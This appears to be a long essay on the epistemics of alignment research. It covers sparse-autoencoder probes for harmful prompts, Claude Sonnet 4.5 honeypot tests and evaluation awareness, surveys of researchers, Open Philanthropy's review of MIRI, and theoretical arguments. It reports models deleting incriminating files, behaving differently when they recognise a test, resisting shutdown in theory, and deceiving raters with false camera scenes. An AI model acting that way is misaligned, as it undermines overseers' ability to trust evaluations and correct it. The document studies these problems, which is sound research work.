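Through 2024, researchers made steady progress on what they could measure. New designs reproduced the activations more accurately with the same number of entries, and SAEs still worked when trained on the largest models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the DeepMind team wrote that it was unclear what these improvements meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

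These measures count as progress only if the dictionary entries are concepts. A JPEG file can store a photograph very accurately as a sum of simple wave patterns, but the waves are not the objects in the photograph. An SAE might likewise reconstruct a model's activations accurately from entries that are not the model's concepts. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to compare the dictionary with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial data, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

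The DeepMind team found the problem sooner by testing whether SAEs could do a useful job better than a simple method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared the two at recognising when a user is asking for help with something harmful. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE version computed the same kind of sum from one or more dictionary entries.

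The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text intended to make a model ignore its rules). It then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful. For instance, a user might quote a dangerous request and ask the model to repeat it in capital letters.

The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on the unfamiliar prompts because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should keep working when the wording changes, whereas a linear probe can use anything that happens to distinguish the training examples. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those it was trained on and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE dictionary entry could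 not fit the training prompts. A probe using about twenty entries could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored less than 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent, and this had almost no effect on the probes' scores for familiar prompts.

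Other researchers were getting similar results, and by 2025 several studies had found uses for SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that each study had looked at a single example in detail, and that some had compared SAEs with weaker alternatives than others had. If weak alternatives made SAEs look good, these successes are not independent evidence. The same group, which had wanted SAEs to win, wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results had "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method.

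SAEs remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. While preparing its experiment, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts was the one for question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this flaw and others like it, which presumably helped the linear probes too. Researchers have also used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

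It is harder to say how much the failure proves. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could have lost. They also came to doubt their original reason for expecting an SAE probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models contain neat concepts, but better evidence that a year of improving measurements had not produced a tool that did this job well. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, mainly because many other practical tests had also gone badly.

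Ground truth exposed the assumption. A person can read a prompt and label it harmful without any theory of what happens inside the model, and Google DeepMind now judges its tools by tasks with this kind of independent check. No comparable check exists for the claim that a tool would reveal deception in a much more capable system, because nobody has labelled examples from such a system. Researchers can partly make up for this by deliberately training a model to have a known flaw, called a model organism, and testing whether the tool finds the flaw. But they then have to assume that the model organism resembles the more capable system. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score very well in tests and still miss real strategic deception.

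### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the honeypots

In 2025, Anthropic ran a test that a model could pass either because it behaved well or because it recognized the test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company gave it 100 honeypots, which are invented situations where a model working by itself has an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence that it had been recommending companies that paid it. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published report on its tests. But more than 80 percent of the time, it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

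Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Anthropic's researchers wanted to find out how Sonnet 4.5 would behave without it, so they tried to suppress it by altering the model's activations. For example, they recorded the activations for a sentence describing an assistant being tested and for one describing an assistant in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two is a list of numbers, called a direction, that should roughly represent being tested. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at every word while the model worked through the honeypots. They tried fourteen directions, ten of which came from an SAE.

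All fourteen made the model mention testing less often, and some also made it misbehave. The worst made it misbehave in 8 to 9 percent of the honeypots, while most did so in 1 to 5 percent or none. As a control, the researchers pushed the activations in ten random directions taken from the SAE. The model then mentioned testing a little less, but never misbehaved.

In one of the honeypots, the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students and could delete the incriminating files before an inspection. It normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the activation direction associated with being tested, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model may have recognised the test without saying so, and that this affected its decision.

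Google DeepMind describes the case more confidently than Anthropic did. In its account, Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass, the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and suppressing this awareness revealed misbehaviour about 8 percent of the time. The numbers match the system card, but 8 percent is about the highest figure any of the fourteen directions produced. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. That explanation is less alarming, but under either one the tests would make the model look safer than it is.

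Evaluation awareness explains at most part of the improvement. Anthropic repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in every one and never misbehaved. Suppressing its evaluation awareness raised misbehaviour to only a few percent, compared with more than 40 percent for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10 percent of the time, and suppression caused no misbehaviour. If the model were behaving well only because it recognised tests, suppression should have had a much larger effect.

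Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a situation it took to be real. The 8 percent could be too high, because Anthropic adjusted the strength of the push to get a visible effect, and the push may have damaged the model's reasoning. The model deleted the files without the deliberation that normally comes before such an act. A direction might also combine recognition of a test with something about ethics, so that suppressing the first would weaken the second. Anthropic thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

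The figure could also be too low, because the model may still have partly recognised the tests. With only 100 prompts, eight failures are compatible with an underlying rate of about 4 to 15 percent. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is also uncertain, because that model's 11 percent was measured without suppressing its evaluation awareness. Suppression might have raised that figure too.

Other tests of Sonnet 4.5 appeared to confirm that it was safer than earlier models. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from a larger set of scenarios and found deceptive actions in two. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in any of its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12 percent for other models.

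This evidence from three separate organisations is weaker than it looks, because all of them used artificial scenarios and both outside groups found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models. The Institute had also based its tests partly on Anthropic's. Apollo said it could not rule out that its results were at least partly due to evaluation awareness. The number of prompts does not strengthen the evidence much either, because a model that recognises one variant of a scenario as a test will probably recognise the others. When Anthropic later tested its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it chose not to publish full results from a similar set of prompts. In a passage of the report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that the prompts were many similar variants of three scenarios, and that the model had often recognised all three as tests.

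Anthropic's staff had also used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary work, and they saw no significant difference between how it behaved there and how it behaved in tests. That is reassuring about ordinary work, but such work rarely gives a model the temptations in the honeypots.

### When a model stops mentioning the test

Anthropic noticed the problem mainly because Sonnet 4.5 kept writing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers also found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for fake or suspicious content had become stronger during training. Neither sign is certain to appear next time.

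The UK AI Security Institute later compared two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of test situations, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the models mentioned tests unprompted fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show that a model may mention tests less often either because it recognises fewer of them or because it has stopped saying so.

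They investigated whether researchers could detect the silent kind by looking inside a model. They trained an existing model to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to say nothing about testing in its reasoning. The symbol gave them something close to ground truth. They then checked whether ten linear probes and two newer interpretability methods could predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. None of them predicted it reliably.

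Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because their model relies on conspicuous clues. It may also be unrepresentative. The model printed the symbol for 99.7 percent of the questions from one standard exam-style test, but for only 0.2 percent of scenarios like those in which earlier Claude models had blackmailed people. We therefore learn more from the experiment about recognising exam questions than about recognising honeypots. Probes can also appear to work for the wrong reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that they may be detecting the format of a prompt.

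Researchers can suppress a model's evaluation awareness without detecting it in each conversation, so suppression may still be useful where detection fails. But it does not always reveal hidden misbehaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppression did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tested. The researchers could not run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned testing more often than any other model in their sample and showed little self-preservation. They therefore could not tell whether it was well behaved or only careful because it suspected a test.

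Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models misbehave in some tests because they are trying to do what researchers seem to want. In one open model, strengthening SAE features for flattery increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features for scheming did. If this is right, some alarming results are as doubtful as some reassuring ones.

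Developers have begun to take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes similar doubts about training that OpenAI and Apollo used to reduce scheming. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations appeared to distinguish tests from real use, though the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

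This assumption is easier to examine than most because developers can repeat Anthropic's check on each new model whose activations they can alter. They can also compare tests with real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running tasks from real use inside a test environment to see what reveals that it is a test. But developers could not safely compare tests with real use for a system capable of taking over, so they could not tell whether suppressing its awareness of a test had made it behave as it would in real use.

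## How do researchers judge work whose outcome they cannot see?

A funder choosing between two proposals for alignment research has to decide years before anyone could learn which would have prevented harm. In most sciences, the funder can ask specialists, who agree well enough about their field's purpose to judge which results would be useful, but specialists in alignment often disagree about what their field is for.

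### What it means to lack a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for what specialists normally share: roughly, a common theory, a set of problems worth solving and a standard for what counts as solving them. Scientists who have a paradigm spend most of their time on what Kuhn called normal science, which resembles puzzle-solving. They assume that each puzzle has an answer and that their colleagues will recognise it.

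Early eighteenth-century researchers studying electricity had no shared paradigm. Some treated attraction as the basic effect, some gave repulsion equal weight, and others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. Each group could explain some experiments but had trouble with the rest. They found common ground only after Benjamin Franklin offered a theory that explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. People who call alignment pre-paradigmatic mean that, like early research on electricity, it has no agreed problems, methods or standards for judging solutions.

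Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs as a problem gets bigger, is a good contrast. Researchers in the field sort problems into classes by difficulty and try to prove which classes differ. Suppose someone proves that a new kind of delivery-planning problem is "NP-complete". A specialist who has never heard of the author knows at once that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, that most researchers believe no such method exists, and that delivery companies should look for approximate answers.

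An alignment paper may never state what its author assumes about how future AI will work and how it will go wrong, so readers often have to infer this from the author's name. Two readers might both accept a paper's proof that a certain idealised agent will let people switch it off, yet disagree about its value. One thinks it solves part of the central problem, while the other thinks real systems will be so unlike the idealised agent that the proof is irrelevant.

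Parts of the field now look more like normal science. People who test language models for dangerous behaviour share tools and data, and can usually say which of two methods did better. They may still disagree completely about whether better results on current models matter for later ones.

Agreeing on a single paradigm would have drawbacks for alignment research. Researchers could all study one basic idea, such as what makes something an agent with goals, in the hope that alignment will be easy once they understand it. But sciences have often taken decades or centuries to get from their first paradigm to one that answered the questions people ended up caring about, and AI may not leave that much time. Researchers could instead fix the definition of the problem, say by agreeing that "AI" means a language model and "aligned" means that it follows instructions. Work would then go faster, but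 nobody would be checking whether the definition was right. The history of electricity also suggests that rival schools are useful. People who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led them to the Leyden jar. A field that had already settled on attraction as the basic phenomenon might never have tried.

Some alignment researchers reply that they know of nobody who wants to force agreement, and that "pre-paradigmatic" is mostly a complaint about how confusing the field is. Physicists stopped using classical mechanics to describe atoms because it predicted the wrong results. But two alignment programmes can predict the same result for every experiment on present models and differ only about systems nobody has built, so ordinary work within them won't show which is right. Their supporters could still try to agree on whether each programme, if it succeeded, would help to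 align a very capable system. This weaker kind of agreement seems worth having, and it wouldn't require them to agree about which programme is more likely to succeed.

### How far researchers disagree

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how it had probably happened. They sent out the questions in August 2020, and 75 people replied. The survey offered five possibilities:

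- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world;
- developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control of them;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose some of their influence over the future;
- advances in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

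The researchers disagreed about how likely the five scenarios were, even though the median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of them, and 20 percent for "other scenarios". For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of researchers gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That average would have been about 28 if the researchers had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer.

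The respondents were not confident in their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about fair dice). Since entering the field, 69 percent had come to think the first scenario less likely, although it had received far more study than the others. Clarke and colleagues note that respondents may only have come to expect something else to happen first. The survey predates today's general-purpose systems, so it shows what researchers believed when they had much less to observe.

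By 2024 researchers had more to observe, but many were dissatisfied with the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom answered an appeal on the discussion site LessWrong. Only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. Respondents generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and about interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory.

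The survey also asked people to guess what their colleagues thought. They guessed badly on some questions, such as AGI timelines, where most did not expect AGI within five years but believed that most others did. They were very good at guessing which research directions others found promising, and Berg and colleagues describe them as well calibrated. But people can know which directions their colleagues favor without knowing whether those directions will work.

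The Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of extinction-level risks, surveyed its attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25 percent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. Some of this spread comes from the wording, because attendees disagreed about whether losing control counts if human values survive. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more effort into the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards putting in less.

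Critics of the 2026 survey pointed out that the organisers had invited people with a fairly similar outlook, so a wider sample would probably have disagreed more. People who give 5 percent and 95 percent on similar evidence cannot both be judging it well, and no one has had the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary before trusting a hunch. A funder who consults one of these experts will therefore learn more about that expert's assumptions than about the risk.

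### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016, when it considered a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had worried about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, but it was outside mainstream academia and its research often did not fit any established subfield. Open Philanthropy decided to review the work in depth and published a frank account of its reasons.

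In its main programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI studied what good reasoning would look like in principle, even on an impossibly large computer. Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi might put the chance that it is a 5 at one in ten. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. The theory gives the statement a probability of 0 or 1, as if everyone had already done the calculation. MIRI expected advanced AI to face such questions constantly, and doubted that people could make its reasoning reliable without a theory of how to answer them.

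MIRI picked five recent results for the review, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided four of the papers among themselves, with two advisers reading each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so it presented the work to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

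The reviewers could check the mathematics. One found gaps in the main proof of a paper about learning from delayed results, and thought they would take considerable effort to fix. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, replied publicly in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that one of the paper's authors had since supplied clarifications. Anyone with the right training could read the proof and the clarifications and decide whether the proof now worked.

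They had no comparable way to check whether the papers mattered. One adviser said he would rather see research like the finding that a popular training algorithm systematically overestimated how well things would go, which came with a correction that also improved its performance. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Reviewers could not settle either question by reading the papers more carefully.

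Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared MIRI's output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's language models, led to transformative AI within twenty years. This scenario looks much more likely now than it did then, ten years ago.

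The advisers disagreed about how much the programme could achieve if it went well. Some thought a version of it could have significant value. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and the funder thought he might understand the problem better. That is plausible, but he had also worked with MIRI, so he may have shared some of its assumptions. Without knowing whether those assumptions were right, the funder couldn't tell how much extra weight to give his view.

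Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and thought one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It gave something mainly because it was uncertain of its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and if it was better than it looked, hardly anyone else would pay for it. Open Philanthropy also wanted a greater variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early on. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

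### What a lukewarm review is worth

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had asked Soares to predict the reviews before they came in. Soares expected most to be lukewarm. For one of the papers on logical uncertainty, he gave a 60 percent chance that an outside reviewer would say "meh", and 20 percent each for "good" and "bad". MIRI also warned that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

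If that warning was right, the reviews contained little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside reviewer has an 80 percent chance of being lukewarm about real progress and a 90 percent chance of being lukewarm about work that is making no progress. A lukewarm review would then lower a funder's confidence in the work only from 50 to 47 percent. An enthusiastic review, which is twice as likely if the progress is real, would raise it from 50 to 67 percent. But a group that had achieved nothing could give the same warning, so the warning isn't evidence that MIRI was making progress.

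Writing the predictions down in advance at least let people check them. Soares correctly predicted that a reviewer would fault the paper on delayed results for ignoring standard simplifications. But he had also said he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. He gave the paper on self-reasoning only a 10 percent chance of a good outside review, yet it was the paper that most impressed its reviewer.

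A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety eventually reviewed logical induction very favourably, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected, with $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

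The funder had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited, so it was reasonable to treat the review as new evidence. But the number of people a funder has asked should still matter. If each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of being enthusiastic about work that will produce nothing useful, a funder who consults eight of them has a 57 percent chance of hearing from at least one enthusiast.

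### Can the field recognise progress?

Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the field was not making real progress and would be unable to recognise it if it did. He had earlier described what he thought progress looked like in a note that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the 2016 review, part of which Soares reprints. He wrote that progress at that stage mostly meant becoming less confused. People used to joke that an AI should have an off switch but that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Yudkowsky counted it as progress when people realised that nobody knew how to build a system that doesn't mind whether someone presses the switch. He also counted it as progress when the researcher Stuart Armstrong then proposed a way to build one, even though the proposal completely failed.

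Yudkowsky expected that the ideas people eventually use in safe AI would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. He often saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If so, reviewers who judge papers by technical difficulty will reward the wrong ones. But an outsider can hardly apply his standard, because a deep simple idea and an obvious one may look the same to anyone who hasn't spent years on the problem. The few people who have spent that long on it are also likely to share his assumptions.

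Yudkowsky's claim is too strong for some of the field's work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, recognised that sparse autoencoders had fallen short and turned mostly to other work. Researchers can sometimes recognise failure in conceptual work too, as MIRI's staff did when they saw why Armstrong's proposal would not work. Yudkowsky could answer that neither example shows that anyone would recognise a method that succeeds on systems far beyond human ability, and he seems to be right about that so far.

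In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth argued that researchers drift towards problems on which they can get results and away from the ones that matter. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. If people who see how hard their problem is leave, while people working on easier problems stay because they have results to show, the field will fill up with the second group, who will then advise newcomers and review grant proposals.

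The 2024 survey gives him some support. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer testing and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. But they are guessing at the respondents' motives, and they have a stake in the answer because their company, AE Studio, favours neglected approaches. Researchers would also prefer testing and interpretability if these were the most useful areas.

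One critic replied that Wentworth was far too confident about Bob, who works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. Theorists have found cases where debate might fail, but nobody has proved that it can't work well enough in practice. Similarly, nobody knows a fast method for finding the shortest route through any set of cities, but there are fast methods for restricted versions of the problem. Researchers who kept working on debate found in experiments that more persuasive AI debaters led judges to more truthful answers. They would not have learned this if they had given up at the first theoretical objection. The critic hopes that a combination of imperfect methods can align the first AI systems able to help with alignment research. Wentworth doubts that such methods will be enough, and researchers can't determine which of them is right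 from experiments on debate between present models.

Wentworth might accept research that is too limited to solve the problem if he expected it to lead to something better. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* describes a conversation in which he guessed that the field was about three paradigms away from the right one. The essay also describes his disagreement with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt about AI control, though its writer calls this memory unreliable. AI control aims to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and Wentworth doubted that it would lead to better paradigms. Greenblatt replied below the essay that he didn't remember the exact conversation, but that he would expect control to help people get a huge amount of useful work out of AI, some of which might go towards aligning much more capable systems. Even if control did everything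 Greenblatt hopes for, it could still fail by Wentworth's standard if it didn't lead to a better paradigm.

Another commenter there suggested that checkable results attract so much attention in a divided field because people who disagree about what a thing is can still agree that somebody has made it work. Franklin's work on electricity had roughly this effect. A preference for visible results can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the thing that works has little to do with the problem people wanted to solve.

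### Would stricter norms help?

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes eight rules for documenting and checking claims. The rules follow the example of aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to give evidence that something will *not* happen. Researchers would announce their hypotheses in advance, publish their code and data unless doing so was dangerous, and report failures as well as successes. They would claim no more than their evidence supports and label speculation as such. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They would also maintain their data and models for others to use, publish critical reviews alongside their papers, and keep an up-to-date record of what they don't know.

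To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie looked for five simple signs of good practice in ten alignment papers.

| What he looked for | Papers that had it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
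| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations, though Navaie says he deliberately set a low bar for this. In a separate check of eight papers, he found almost none of the structured, quantified accounts of uncertainty that his rules require.

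Navaie says that his pilot is only indicative. Ten papers is a very small sample, and he coded them all himself, so nobody knows whether another reader would have given the same answers. He also wrote the rules that the results support. He is working on a study of at least thirty papers with a second coder.

Navaie's intervals allow for the small sample but not for mistakes in coding the papers. When none of n papers has a feature, the interval's upper limit is 1.96² / (n + 1.96²), which is 27.8 percent for ten papers and would be 11.4 percent for thirty. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That goes a little too far, since more than a quarter of papers could have it without contradicting his figures. A new paper also can't cite later replications. For example, several groups tested the claims made for sparse autoencoders, but mostly after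 other researchers had published those claims.

Independent checks would probably have caught the gaps in MIRI's proof earlier, but they would help less with an assumption that the checkers share with the original team. Navaie claims only that his rules would make it easier for outsiders to inspect and challenge the evidence, not that they would show any AI system to be safe. Outside checks also require enough qualified reviewers, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one with the right background for the paper on self-reasoning.

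## What can be learned by reasoning alone?

In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing proved that no program can examine every other program and correctly say whether it will ever stop. The proof applies to every computer built since, because it depends only on what a program is. Alignment researchers would like to know similar things about AI systems that don't exist yet. Shimi, whose comparison with an unknown disease made their position look hopeless, thinks theoretical computer science offers a way to understand what they can achieve. He compares three of the best-known arguments in alignment with methods that computer scientists use to draw conclusions where they cannot simply measure.

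### Arguments about systems nobody has built

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources. His broader thesis, which researchers call instrumental convergence, also covers other useful intermediate aims, such as staying in operation.

Alex Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about it, and a small case shows the idea. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values to these outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on an outcome that requires staying on. So for three quarters of these goals, the best plan begins with avoiding the off switch. The theorems extend this counting to larger environments that have the right symmetries.

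Shimi compares this with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as planning a factory's output. The algorithm is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why it is usually fast by showing that the bad inputs are isolated, so a little random noise usually turns them into easy ones. In Shimi's comparison, the isolated inputs correspond to goals that give an agent no reason to seek power, so developers who aim for one will probably miss. The comparison is loose, because swapping the values of two outcomes can change a goal completely. The counting shows that goals of this kind are rare, but it tells us little about what happens if developers narrowly miss one.

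Neither Bostrom nor Turner claims that every goal has this effect, or that developers choose goals at random. In the small case, a developer who gives the highest value to being switched off gets an agent that lets people switch it off. The theorems also describe agents that follow the best possible plan, which trained systems generally don't. In the comments under *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), one reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would also collapse immediately, yet people can safely bet on new bridges staying up. Another replied that this is only because somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands. I think both are right about counting possible goals, which gives us a reason to worry when nobody knows how to choose a system's goals but can't show how likely training is to produce a bad one.

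Changes in what people want make the problem described by Goodhart's law harder. The law seems to assume a true objective that the proxy drifts away from, so a critic might say that if people's wants change, there is no fixed objective to miss. Computer scientists often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that anyone who could solve the first could also solve the second. In this case, a method that kept a proxy close to a moving target would also work for a fixed one. So if developers can't find a proxy that stays close to a fixed target under heavy optimisation, they shouldn't expect to find one for a target that moves.

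This argument infers that the moving version is hard from the difficulty of the fixed version, so it works only if the fixed version is hard. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some proxies hold up well enough. Shimi also says that people dispute whether the moving version is harder. A method that could follow a target however it moved could also follow a fixed one, but human wants don't move in every possible way, and they often move towards what people are used to. If an AI system gives people something slightly different from what they wanted, they may be content with it a year later. Whether the system has then hit its target is a question about values, which can't be answered by comparing how hard the two versions are.

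Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's competence does not determine its goals. Shimi compares it with results from computer scientists' attempts to settle whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They haven't settled the question, but they have shown that three families of proof technique are not enough by themselves, so they can quickly reject a proposed proof that uses only those techniques. Newcomers to alignment often suggest that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise what its makers really wanted and therefore do it. Researchers can use the orthogonality thesis to reject this suggestion in a similar way, because understanding what people want doesn't make a system care about it.

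MIRI recounted in January 2024 that Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into the matter, he concluded that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. He had no advanced AI system on which to test the assumption, so this is a case of reasoning correcting a research programme.

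The thesis removes one reason for optimism but not others. We can't infer from it what goals a system trained on human writing will have, and such a system might turn out well for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. The thesis also has exceptions, because some goals require a minimum of competence, but these exceptions don't make the newcomers' suggestion correct.

### Christiano's search for failure stories

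All three arguments are mainly about why alignment is difficult. Christiano instead wanted to use theory to find a method that works. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training algorithm and looks for a plausible story in which it produces such a system. If he finds one, he revises the algorithm and starts again. He also rejects algorithms that would make the AI uncompetitive, because developers would not use them.

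In one of Christiano's examples, an AI system watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they would show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan with the best-rated video. In his failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters do. Some of its possible plans would gain influence in ways the raters can't follow, then use it to make the cameras show a pleasant but false scene. The false scene looks better to the raters than any real future, so the system chooses one of those plans.

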